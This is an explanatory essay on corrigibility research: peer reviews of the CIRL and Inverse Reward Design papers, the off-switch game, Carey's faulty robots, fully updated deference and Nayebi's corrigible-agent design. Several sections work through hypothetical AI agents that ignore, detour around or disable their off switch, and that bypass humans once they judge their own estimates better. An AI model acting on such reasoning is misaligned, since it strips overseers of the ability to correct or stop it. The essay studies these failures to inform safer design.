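Recent work on language models also cites the 2017 paper. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) presents a Bayesian framework for checking and refining a language model's objectives, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to small grid worlds to study how language-model agents exploit faulty rewards. The original method would be much harder to use on a large language model, because it requires working out how R would have behaved under each alternative proxy. In Lavaland this takes a short calculation. For a language model, it could take a separate training run for every alternative, unless developers found a way to predict the result with less computation.

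## What reviewers asked for and what the papers gave them

NIPS published the anonymous reviews of the two Berkeley papers it accepted, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016 and *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017. None of the seven reviewers discussed shutdown or catastrophic risk, and only one mentioned value alignment. They treated the papers as ordinary work on reinforcement learning and robotics and asked whether the models were new, the proofs sound and the experiments convincing.

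The reviews don't include scores, and the proceedings contain only accepted papers, so the reviews show what reviewers noticed but not why the conference accepted the papers.

### Reviews of the cooperative game

The four reviewers of the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues disagreed about its value. Reviewer 2 had mixed views but liked the "general unifying framework", which covers both inverse reinforcement learning and optimal teaching. Reviewer 3 thought the model was novel and might have practical impact. Reviewer 1 also found it novel, but not yet convincing in practice. Reviewer 4 doubted both its novelty and its technical quality.

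The theorems did not impress the reviewers. Reviewer 2 called the results "quite straightforward" and the proofs a bit hand-wavy. Reviewer 3 didn't find the results particularly deep, and thought the paper's main value depended on how realistic and important its model was. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors might have agreed. He said on the AXRP podcast that they wanted to extend the Markov decision process only as much as they needed to include a second player who doesn't know the objective. He also said that the point of the off-switch game was "not that hard to show with math".

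Reviewer 4 raised the most serious objection, that the proof of the main theorem was either wrong or unclear. The proof replaces H and R with a coordinator and includes the claim that R can simulate it. The reviewer saw a contradiction, because the coordinator also gives H a lookup table whose output depends on θ, which R can't see. But R doesn't have to use the table. It sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can work out both players' instructions and carry out only its own. H works out the same instructions and looks up her own θ in the table. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, although the proof could have explained this step better.

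Reviewer 1 asked whether H has a reason to depart from expert demonstration only because she and R have different abilities. That is true in the paperclip example, where H makes two items and R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose instead that R could make only what H can: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. A robot that expects an expert would then do best to copy whatever H made. The total value to H would be 4(1 − θ) for staples, 2 for one of each and 4θ for paperclips, so making one of each would never be better than both alternatives. At θ = 0.49, the totals are 2.04, 2 and 1.96, so H should make two staples, as an expert would. H departs from expert demonstration in the original example because R makes more items in total when it makes a mixture (100 instead of 90), while H makes two either way.

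Expert demonstration isn't always the best choice, even when H and R have equal abilities. In the grid experiment, H and R steered the same robot with the same moves, and instructive demonstrations still did better than expert ones. R started from a random square, so copying H's path was not enough. The published proof contains a mention of R's different capabilities but no discussion of how much the result depends on them.

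Reviewer 2 suspected that the expert did badly in the grid experiment because R saw only one path. The published experiment still uses one path per demonstration, so it can't rule this out. An expert who started from several squares might have visited several good areas, and R could then have learned much of what it learned from the instructive path.

The same reviewer found it strange that both players know the probabilities of the different values of θ, which look more like R's private starting belief. The published model keeps this assumption. H needs it to teach, because she can choose an informative action only if she can predict what R will conclude from it, which depends on what R already believed. Mirenzi and Admoni's 2026 experiments showed that the assumption matters. Teachers who didn't know what the robot had already learned wasted some of their lessons.

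### Changes to the text, and the missing human data

Reviewer 3 wanted a motivating example much earlier than page 6, where the first one appeared. The published paper discusses a robot and a cup of coffee in its introduction, which may be a response to this request. But Reviewer 1 called the paperclip example a "coffee supplier" example, which suggests that the submitted draft already mentioned coffee.

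Some smaller problems remain in the published text. Reviewer 3 pointed out that the letter H stood for both the human and the length of the game, and it still does. Reviewer 2 marked a redundant word for deletion, but it is still there.

Reviewer 1's main request was for an experiment with real data, and the published paper has none. Every human in it is a program.

*Showing versus Doing*, by Ho and colleagues, was accepted at the same conference and tested a similar idea about teaching on people, but its six reviewers had many criticisms. One asked why some statistical tests were one-sided and others two-sided. Another doubted that the first experiment was worth including, and suggested that the teachers' moves might simply have been more random, in which case any model with more noise would have fitted them better. A third noticed that the algorithm couldn't run as printed, because the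 condition for entering its main loop was false from the start.

NIPS accepted both papers, so a paper about people teaching robots did not need an experiment with people. Including one did not protect a paper from criticism, because it gave the reviewers more to check.

### Reviews of inverse reward design

The 2017 reviews of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were warmer. Reviewer 1 called the formulation "quite elegant", said it offered useful new perspectives on value alignment, and recommended acceptance. Reviewer 3 found the problem interesting and relevant to the real world. Reviewer 2 also thought the idea was very interesting, but couldn't follow the paper's central derivation.

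Reviewer 2 confused two sums. Bayes' rule always involves a sum over everything H might truly want, which only rescales the result. The other sum is Z, the normalizing constant from which R learned everything in the grass example, and it runs over the proxies H might have written. The reviewer thought the paper meant the first sum, and so couldn't see why it described the sum as running over proxies.

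The reviewer suspected that only the notation was wrong and that the experiments had probably used the right formula, but said the draft didn't give enough information to tell. After the authors replied, the reviewer understood the section much better and updated the score.

In the published paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Z out as a separate formula and explain that it belongs to the probability of the proxy. They also use the fuller notation whose absence had confused the reviewer. They probably wrote these passages in response to the reviewer, since the passages address the complaint directly.

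Reviewer 2 also asked how to choose R's prior. The published paper says only that the prior must give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that much of the work on assistance games still lacked a rigorous way to develop priors. He thought choosing the right features was a large part of the problem. His example was Facebook, which can measure how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it.

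Two reviewers also couldn't make sense of a picture about a race, and the published version of "Inverse Reward Design" has a picture of a robot and lava in its place. Reviewer 3 counted three approximation methods, but the published paper describes two. The abstract on the conference's pre-proceedings page gives the example of a car that learns on clean roads and then drives too fast on snowy ones, while the final abstract mentions new types of terrain instead. The paper seems to have been reorganized around lava, which made it easier to follow.

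Some errors remained after review. Reviewer 3 listed a misprint, "the these new cells", that is still in the published version. Reviewer 2 asked why the terms of one sum were numbered from 0 instead of 1, and the numbering hasn't changed. The sum seems to be in the same equation that lacks an exponential in the preprint. If the exponential was already missing from the draft, none of the three reviewers noticed.

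Reviewer 1's main criticism was that the experiments used toy problems. The reviewer wanted to see the method in a realistic setting, with a reward function that came from a person. The paper left studies with people to future work, and Hadfield-Menell later included some in his thesis.

Despite these complaints, NIPS chose the paper for an oral presentation, a format it reserves for a small share of accepted papers.

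### How the papers made an informal worry reviewable

Both NIPS papers made small changes to models that reinforcement learning researchers already knew, so reviewers didn't have to believe that advanced AI is dangerous to evaluate them. The cooperative game adds a second player to a Markov decision process and hides the reward from one of the two. *Inverse Reward Design* starts from Singh and colleagues' reward design problem but solves for the true reward instead of the proxy. The two IJCAI papers made similarly small changes to the cooperative game, one reducing it to a single proposal and the other repeating it over many orders. This made the models easy to relate to existing work. Reviewer 1 in 2016, for example, summed up the cooperative game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs.

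The new models also included methods that reviewers knew. Inverse reinforcement learning is R's best response to an expert in the cooperative game, and an approximation to the full calculation in the 2017 paper. The off-switch game has a similar link to Good's theorem on the value of information. Reviewers liked these connections, and Reviewer 1 in 2017 called the link to inverse reinforcement learning a "pleasant surprise".

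The cooperative-game paper's theory relied mainly on a reduction of the game to a POMDP and on a counterexample, the paperclip game. Such results need only short proofs, which helps explain why reviewers found them straightforward.

The experiments compared each new method with the practice its paper criticized, which was expert demonstration in 2016 and taking the reward function literally in 2017. The researchers designed the 2016 experiment like a psychology study, with a hypothesis, manipulated variables and dependent measures. That design gives a clear answer about the simulated world, but it can't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere, because the researchers built the problem into the test.

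The papers' examples were set in homes and offices, with robots that made coffee and office supplies or drove across a lawn. The papers also used "robot" to mean any artificial agent. Lawrence Chan, who joined the Berkeley group as an intern in 2017, says in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) that this was because some of the people involved were roboticists and because some academics in the mid-2010s were still "pretty allergic" to the term "AI".

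The larger worry is explicit in the cooperative-game paper. Its abstract begins by saying that autonomous systems should pose no unwarranted risks, and its conclusion returns to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning about putting purposes into machines. It cites *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. The paperclips are probably an allusion to his thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The reviewers ignored nearly all of this, although one wanted more about King Midas.

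Two of the papers left hard questions for later. In 2016, Reviewer 3 noticed that a footnote postponed the case of several optimal plans and asked for more discussion. The published conclusion still leaves open how two independent players would settle on one plan. The 2017 paper also leaves asking the designer follow-up questions to future work.

The table shows how each of the four papers turned an informal question into something the authors could prove or test.

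| Paper | Informal question | Formal stand-in | Result | What was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | How can a machine learn what people want? | A game with a shared reward that only H knows | The game reduces to a POMDP, and expert demonstration is not always H's best choice | How H and R agree on a plan; how to make R care about H's reward |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Will a machine let people switch it off? | One proposed action of uncertain value, which H can veto | An uncertain R gains by waiting for a rational H | The burden on H's time; an R that learns in the wrong way |
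| *Should Robots be Obedient?* | Should a machine follow an order that looks mistaken? | A series of orders from an H who sometimes errs | R can do better than blind obedience, but may do worse if its model lacks features | Actions with lasting effects; asking H what she meant |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | What if the written goal leaves something out? | A proxy reward that R treats as evidence | With cautious planning, R usually avoids lava that its designer forgot | Complicated rewards; repeated mistakes; real designers |

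The models in the first two rows leave out the most. People who worry about shutdown often imagine a machine whose goals conflict with theirs, and both models exclude that case by giving R the same reward as H.

Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that designing a current system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought the methods then available for tracking uncertainty were too weak for any system capable enough to be a threat. He expected the models to be useful mainly for identifying which research was worth doing, such as finding better ways to estimate uncertainty about what people want.

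### What could not get through peer review

In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell said that the cooperative game can be used to formalize the limits on how well people can intentionally communicate their goals. The host, Daniel Filan, said he hadn't got this from the paper. Hadfield-Menell agreed that it might not be there, describing it as part of the paper's motivation and "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

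Hadfield-Menell was talking about an argument that connects the model to existential risk. A designer who specifies an AI system is in effect choosing the right action for every situation it could meet. Nobody can think about all of them, and people struggle even to imagine very strange ones. He distinguished between information about what will happen and information about how much people would value it. An AI system can find out a great deal about what will happen, but it can learn what people value only through a limited channel. He concluded that a system should limit some of its behaviour, such as how quickly it changes the world, according to how much it knows about people's goals. In this argument H is humanity as a whole, and she has to say what she wants before an increasingly powerful R acts on it.

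The remark is a recollection, and its date is approximate, since the paper came out in 2016. The reviews can't confirm it, because the authors never submitted this argument for review. But they show that reviewers wanted precise definitions and experiments, both of which would have been hard to supply for an argument about all of humanity and its future machines.

Papers could pass peer review when they treated shutdown as a property of a formal model, even if the reasons for worrying about it were harder to publish. In the summer of 2016, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established venue, accepted *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper about agents that obey shutdown signals. Krakovna (2016), an AI safety researcher, mentions it in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*. IJCAI accepted *The Off-Switch Game* a year later.

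### Papers that took other routes

The 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues appeared at a workshop, where researchers often present open problems and unfinished work. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that it had inspired the off-switch game and that his group wanted to translate some of its ideas into an assistance game. Soares and colleagues left their problem unsolved and had no experiment and no method that outperformed an existing one. *The Off-Switch Game* answers a narrower question with a theorem. This difference may help explain why the papers appeared at different kinds of venue, but workshop publication doesn't show that a main conference would have rejected the 2015 paper.

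*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a clearer example of rejection. Chan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, wanted to study a human who is still learning what she likes. In January 2018 they submitted a general model and some small experiments to the International Conference on Machine Learning. The reviewers objected that the framework was broad but most of the experiments covered only one simple setting. They asked what the practical lessons were and whether any theorems supported them. Many also wrongly thought the algorithm chose the human's actions instead of the robot's.

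The researchers then narrowed the paper to that simple setting, the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They added theorems, changed the title and submitted the paper to a smaller conference on human–robot interaction, which accepted it for 2019. The whole process took 19 months.

Chan has mixed feelings about the new version. It got published, but its narrower setting removed most of what had made the original model interesting. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Chan says that much of the added material was there to prove competence, so that readers would take seriously the main result, that a robot can stop people from learning what they like if it ignores that they are still learning. Chan now thinks a simple application with real human data would have been better than the other theorems and many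 of the experiments. The paper also never mentioned its direct inspiration, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an omission Chan calls an overreaction to the earlier reviewers.

Reviewers in 2016 criticized the cooperative game paper for its easy theorems and lack of human data, but NIPS accepted it. Chan's first submission offered a related framework without theorems, and the conference rejected it. Two papers can't establish a rule, especially since Chan describes the first submission as very rushed, but they suggest that even simple theorems helped by giving reviewers a definite result to credit.

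In 2020, reviewers were still asking what a general framework was good for. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes a single model for many kinds of human feedback. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers first wondered whether the paper changed anyone's understanding or was closer to a literature review. After the authors replied, the reviewers agreed that it helped researchers compare existing algorithms and types of feedback. An explanation from the authors had also changed how reviewers judged *Inverse Reward Design*.

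### Reception at the conferences

Safety researchers at NIPS paid attention to the questions the reviewers had passed over. In her 2016 report, Krakovna described the cooperative game paper as being about value alignment and listed it first among the work relevant to long-term safety. She also mentioned a workshop poster by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, *Should Robots Have Off Switches?*, about how making robots too compliant can cause harm. The poster was probably an early version of the 2017 obedience paper. Most of the safety papers on her list involved inverse reinforcement learning, and she hoped for more variety the following year.

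A year later, Krakovna (2018) wrote in *Deep Safety* that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She pointed to several talks at the main conference and a workshop on aligned AI. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of three of the four Berkeley papers, ended his keynote by asking how to make sure that machines smarter than people would care about the same things that people do. The Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund the Berkeley work, published both of Krakovna's reports, so they reflect the view of people who already took the problem seriously.

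Krakovna was nonetheless as doubtful about the experiments in *Inverse Reward Design* as the paper's reviewers had been. She found the results encouraging but didn't know whether they would carry over to more complex settings. Disagreements between sensors revealed the false targets in Lavaland, but she thought such disagreements might be much harder to spot in a complicated environment. Like the authors, she worried that the robot would avoid gold as well as lava, and she wanted to see ways for it to explore safely.

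*The Off-Switch Game* had a more specific audience. When Russell gave talks about existential risk to other AI researchers, the question of simply switching a machine off kept coming up. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his group wanted to demonstrate a point about incentives that seemed clear to them but that many colleagues didn't accept. Filan asked whether the paper had convinced those people, and Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really". He thought the case was sound but that the critics had turned to other concerns. Some had worried that talk of existential risk would endanger research funding, and by 2021 they were busier with critics of the harm AI was already doing. He did think the paper and others like it had arguably helped make existential risk less taboo among AI researchers.

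## Wrong models of the human, and robots that have finished learning

The results about deference assume that R's prior and its model of H are right, and that H's decision remains the best information R can get about what she wants. The off-switch game makes both assumptions true by definition. In practice, people try to use an off switch when something has already gone wrong, so it matters how R behaves when these assumptions fail.

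### Four designs and a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied robots with a bug in their reward function. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as did most of the people who wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, and presented the work at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics.

His games extend the supervision model of Milli and colleagues, in which H gives an order and R then does what it thinks best. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. R can take a safe action, worth 1 to H, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It doesn't suspect the error, and it expects H to choose the best action more than 99 percent of the time.

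The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever H orders, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. In 5 percent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these games lower H's average payoff by 2.5. With the best possible orders, all the other games raise it by 1.45, so her average payoff is −1.05. Carey asks whether an off switch can make it positive.

In his first design, the risky path passes through a state where H can order a shutdown and R decides whether to comply. Shutdown is worth 0, but the faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth at least 2, so it carries on. No value of θ in its model would make shutdown the best choice, so it treats the order as one of H's rare mistakes.

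Hard-coding R to obey the shutdown order solves this. H can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that takes the risky action anyway. That earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. She can reach 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ is 0.

The second design keeps the hard-coded switch but lets R avoid the state where the switch works. The faulty robot believes H would press the switch only by mistake. A mistaken press is very unlikely, but the detour carries no penalty, so the robot takes it and the loss returns.

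A designer could instead reward R for shutting down. Carey's third design gives R 100 for a shutdown, although a shutdown is worth nothing to H. The faulty robot expects only 54 otherwise, so it goes to the switch and turns itself off. Every working robot does the same, so H gets nothing from any of them.

The fourth design uses Armstrong's utility indifference. Once R reaches the switch, shutting down gives it the same utility it would have expected from carrying on. Tiny differences in utility then determine whether R goes to the switch. If the detour lowers R's utility by 0.01, R goes to the switch, and H can get 0.9 again. If the detour raises R's utility by 0.01, perhaps because R can reuse the switch's parts, R avoids the switch.

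| Design | What the faulty robot does | H's best expected reward | Condition of corrigibility it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R may ignore the switch | Carries on | −1.05 | Shuts down when asked |
| R must obey, but can go around | Goes around | −1.05 | No incentive to prevent a press; helpers obey too |
| Shutdown pays 100 | Turns itself off, as working robots do | 0 | No incentive to cause a press |
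| Indifference, with a detour that gains 0.01 | Goes around | −1.05 | No incentive to prevent a press; helpers obey too |

The condition about helpers is there because the detour can also represent R rebuilding itself, or building another agent, without the parts that respond to the switch. Carey considered making R exactly indifferent between the two routes, but R's choice would then be undefined. If R broke ties by deferring to H, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would leave it little autonomy.

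None of this contradicts the theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues, which assume that R's posterior is correct. Carey's faulty robot starts from a wrong formula that no order can correct.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed doesn't catch every bug either. In Carey's counterexample, R records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, H always orders the good one, and R passes by predicting her orders perfectly. When R then starts to act for itself, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, R never shuts down after the trial.

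### How much doubt would be enough

The faulty robot ignores H because it gives its own bug a probability of zero. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its formula has the wrong sign. Before H says anything, the probability that the risky action is really harmful is then 5 percent. Suppose also that H slips 1 percent of the time and then picks at random among three options. If she orders a shutdown, the probability of harm rises to

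0.05 × 0.993 / (0.05 × 0.993 + 0.95 × 0.0033) ≈ 0.94

and R shuts down. But if R thinks a sign error is only a one-in-a-thousand possibility, the same order raises the probability of harm to just 13 percent. The 54 it hopes for then outweighs the risk, and it carries on.

So R can recover from a bug if it gives that bug enough probability in advance. Carey doubts that designers can arrange this in general. R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so engineers will use approximations, which can have bugs of their own.

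He therefore argues that the off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible. He wants a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and which works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The module must be able to override R's other decisions. R must have no incentive to damage or ignore it, and should have a small incentive to keep it. Overriding R is not enough, because the robots in the second and fourth designs obey the switch but avoid it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the cooperative game, but he didn't construct one.

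### Why behaviour can't show how reliable H is

R also needs an estimate of how often H makes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that R cannot work this out from her behaviour alone, however long it watches her.

They divide a person into a reward function r, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Her behaviour is p(r). R observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts, but for any reward function, some planner produces exactly what R saw.

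Suppose H rejects every hotel next to a building site. She may dislike noise and choose well, she may love noise and always choose the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no preference and reject such hotels out of habit. If each explanation accounts for all her behaviour, they all predict the same choices in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct.

In the off-switch game, R makes opposite decisions under these two explanations of the same behaviour. For the original hotel, booking at once is worth 10, while waiting is worth 18 if H always chooses well and −8 if she always chooses badly. R therefore defers to her in the first case and bypasses her in the second.

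Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. The perfectly rational, perfectly perverse and purely habitual explanations each need only a description of H's behaviour and a short rule, so they are about as simple as any explanation of that behaviour can be. The true explanation has to include real human biases and is probably more complicated.

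On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell illustrated the same difficulty with the example of a pattern of brain activity that predicts what someone will do next. The pattern might be her anticipation of ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that she dislikes and can't stop. R could establish that the pattern causes her behaviour, but not whether she values the result. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a robot could tell an irrational order from one based on something the robot can't see. Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it can't. The robot's conclusion depends on its prior over what people want and how they turn wants into actions.

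R therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which come from its designer rather than from the data. Fairly weak ones help a lot. If R assumes that people usually choose well when a choice is easy, it can dismiss the perverse explanation. Noisy rationality is an assumption of this kind. But if it is wrong about some consistent human bias, more data won't reveal the error. A model that predicts people better, like the imitation-based ones in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study, doesn't show which explanation is right either, because all the competing explanations can predict equally well.

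### When the switch has nothing left to teach

Even a robot with an accurate model of H may stop deferring to her if it can learn what she wants another way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, called this the *Problem of fully updated deference* in an article on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas.

In the hotel example, H is right 90 percent of the time, so waiting for her decision is worth 15.4. Suppose R can disable the switch and then find out U for itself, perhaps from the local building permits and H's old travel reviews. It then books the hotel only if U is positive, which is worth 18, or 2.6 more than waiting for her.

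If R's research gives the right answer with probability q, whatever U is, then bypassing H is worth 26q − 8. The same formula applied to H's own decisions, so R gains by disabling the switch as soon as its research is more reliable than she is, even if the research is imperfect.

After the research, R has even less reason to wait, because it is now certain, like the robot in the original game that bypasses anyone who ever makes mistakes.

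Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the off-switch paper. In their model, H's decision is R's only source of information about its objective. They write that if R had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide.

Yudkowsky's argument covers a whole future rather than one booking. Scott Alexander explained it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In the essay's example, an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two equally likely theories. If it picks one of them, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. It would rather be shut down if people would achieve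 more than half on their own.

This condition gets easier to meet as the AI becomes less certain. With a thousand equally likely theories, people would need to achieve only a little over 0.1 percent of what is possible. This is the argument for expecting an uncertain AI to accept shutdown. But the AI could instead refuse shutdown, find out which theory is true and act on it, which would achieve everything possible according to its theories. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

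In the hotel example, H benefits when R bypasses her, because R has learned U correctly. In Alexander's example, people want neither paperclips nor staples, and asking them about colours won't reveal this to the AI. The same can happen with the hotel if R's model has no feature for noise. Suppose R concludes that a hotel is worth 30, but noise keeps H awake there, which lowers the true value by 50, to −20. She would press the switch nine times in ten, but R has already disabled it. R therefore stops deferring in the case where H needs it to, because its model lacks a feature, which is also why the obedience model failed.

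Yudkowsky considers several ways to keep the AI uncertain and finds a problem with each. If the AI believes it can't learn the truth by watching people, it has no reason to think their decision to shut it down reflects the truth. If it believes that what people do serves all the remaining theories fairly well, it can probably find something that serves them all better. And if it can't resolve its uncertainty, it acts on the average of its theories, which makes it behave exactly like a robot with a fixed reward function.

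He thinks a solution might require an AI that expects its conclusions about value to be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including that expectation. He compares this to a decision theory puzzle in which Death predicts that whichever city a traveller chooses will be the fatal one. He offers the idea as a research direction and has no worked-out proposal.

### What the replies rescue

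Alexander's essay also includes an exchange in which Russell objected to the claim that nobody knows how to make modern AI systems play assistance games. He said this was true, at most, of systems based purely on deep learning, and pointed out that AlphaZero still searches a tree of moves. Yudkowsky agreed only for simple goals in well-defined environments. AssistanceZero later learned to play a large assistance game with neural networks, which supports Russell's side, but it did so in Minecraft, where the researchers had defined both the goals and the world.

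Russell also thought the argument undervalued learning. Alexander had suggested that a rule for learning human values only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to get the rule right. Russell compared this to complaining that a proven algorithm for square roots only moves the problem of finding square roots. Yudkowsky accepted that a learning rule is probably much simpler than a complete description of human values, and that finding one would be progress towards an AI that people never need to stop. But he argued that this doesn't help people stop an AI whose learning rule is wrong. That is compatible with Russell's claim, which is about getting the values right.

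They disagreed mainly about the prior. Russell said that an AI that starts from a weak prior and gradually learns will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He thought it could become completely certain of something false only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. Yudkowsky replied that an AI will stop asking, even while uncertain, once it expects no further evidence to be worth the effort, and will then act on its average estimate.

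The mathematics supports Yudkowsky on when R stops asking, because a robot that can learn nothing more acts as if its average reward were the true one. But that average is dangerous only if it is far from what people want. Russell argued that if the closest theory in the prior is 0.1 percent away from the truth, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

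A simple bound supports something close to this if R's reward function is within d of the true one for every possible outcome. R can then overrate the outcome it chooses and underrate the best one by at most d each, so H loses at most 2d. This is a strong condition, because a learned reward function may be accurate only for familiar outcomes, and a missing feature can make it badly wrong about others. Yudkowsky expects any rule that people can currently write down to produce an average so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this, and Russell doesn't prove that a good enough prior is achievable.

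Russell's last reply returned to the off-switch game. R can propose any action, even "do nothing and keep observing", and let H veto it. Russell said that R will always choose this unless it already knows what H will decide, in which case it is indifferent. He saw no problem with R continuing to observe if observing is certain to be harmless.

This works if H is perfectly rational. But if H is right 90 percent of the time, an R that has learned the hotel is worth 30 prefers booking it to waiting, which is worth only 27 because H might reject the hotel by mistake. Observation that is itself harmless can also lead R to take a harmful action without first submitting it to H. Russell's reply therefore restores the original theorem, but it doesn't ensure that R defers to people who make mistakes.

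Alexander declined to judge the debate. He thought Yudkowsky was right if the AI could end up with a model of human values that was both wrong and impossible to correct, and Russell was right if it couldn't. Carey's example of a sign error produces such a model, but it doesn't show how common they would be.

A year earlier, on AXRP, Filan had put a similar challenge to Hadfield-Menell. Filan suggested that R would eventually learn everything it could from H's behaviour, and would then be in the situation that Soares and colleagues had described. Hadfield-Menell gave three answers.

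One possibility was that people's preferences may drift, in which case R never finishes learning. Suppose R once knew that the hotel was worth 10 to H, but her tastes may since have shifted by up to 50 in either direction. R's belief again runs from −40 to 60, and waiting is again worth 5.4 more than booking. Drift therefore keeps R uncertain, but R still gains by bypassing H if it can track her tastes more reliably than through the switch.

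He also said that nobody needs an off switch if R's inference is set up correctly and has truly removed the uncertainty. That is true, but it offers no protection if the inference is wrong.

His final answer, which went furthest, was that results like these suggest it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational maximizers in the limit. He expected managing goals to become at least as important a part of AI as pursuing them. This means giving up the idea that deference should follow from maximizing an uncertain reward.

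Earlier in the interview, Filan had said he was nervous about a robot that calculates whether to defer and would prefer one that simply obeys. Hadfield-Menell replied, following the obedience paper, that the right choice depends on how well the designers have identified the features that matter.

### Ranking deference above the task

Some designs reward deference directly, whether or not H's decision is informative. Benavoli and colleagues proposed a simple one that puts shutdown instructions ahead of the task. Nayebi (2025) developed a fuller version in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions of corrigibility in every environment where an agent can be shut down, can tamper with its reward, and can earn reward in states people consider catastrophic. The proposed agent instead has five separate objectives.

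The weights below are an example for the hotel robot, whose task value is always between −60 and 60. They apply if the smallest possible penalty for lack of caution is 0.5.

| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 500 |
| Switch access | 0 if R leaves the switch as likely to work as if it had done nothing, otherwise as low as −1 | 400 |
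| Truthfulness | +1 if everything R tells H is true, otherwise −1 | 300 |
| Caution | 0 if R leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise as low as −1 | 250 |
| Task | The value to H, from −60 to 60 | 1 |

R maximizes the weighted sum. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that the lower objectives can never outweigh a higher one. For deference, the requirement is

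α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

where the αs are the weights in order and B is the largest size of the task value. In the example, 500 is more than 300 + 125 + 60 = 485. Acting without H lowers R's score for deference by 1,000. Even if acting let R tell the truth instead of lying, avoid every side effect and turn the worst task result into the best, it would gain only 600 + 250 + 120 = 970. The 2.6 that R could gain by doing its own research makes no difference.

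Nayebi's first theorem shows that in a single round, if the gaps are large enough, every optimal policy waits for H, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes side effects, then does the task as well as those priorities allow. This holds however often H makes mistakes. It also holds for a robot that has finished learning, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on what R knows. Of the designs in this section, Nayebi's is the clearest answer to the problem of fully updated deference.

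The same property prevents R from taking H's competence into account, so R gives up the 2.6 even if its research is excellent. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to H implies the other. To show that the design does H no harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that H presses the switch whenever she should expect the action to be worse than a shutdown, and that shutting down is itself harmless on average.

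A second theorem allows for errors in the learned objectives and in R's planning. The probability that R acts without permission, lies or has a side effect is at most Cε, where ε combines the two kinds of error. With the weights above, C is about 0.24. For this bound to stay below 1 percent, ε must be under about 0.04, on a scale where deference alone is worth 1,000. Wider gaps reduce C but also magnify any error in the objectives with the largest weights.

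The third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves, but its conditions are far more restrictive than the abstract suggests. Each safety margin must exceed everything R could gain later. Together with the required order of the weights, this means R must value a reward one step away at less than 1/11 of an immediate one, whereas the kitchen robot used a discount factor of 0.9. The bound on failure also multiplies the errors by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. After ten rounds this factor exceeds 2.5 billion, so the bound is useful only if the errors are almost zero.

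The guarantee that H benefits in the long run is even weaker. It applies only if R's expected task value in every safe round is at least the maximum possible, and even then it allows no error. The one-round theorem is therefore the substantial result, and the problem of an agent that plans far ahead remains open.

Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility after someone has tampered with it. Such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible to solve in general. This is the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

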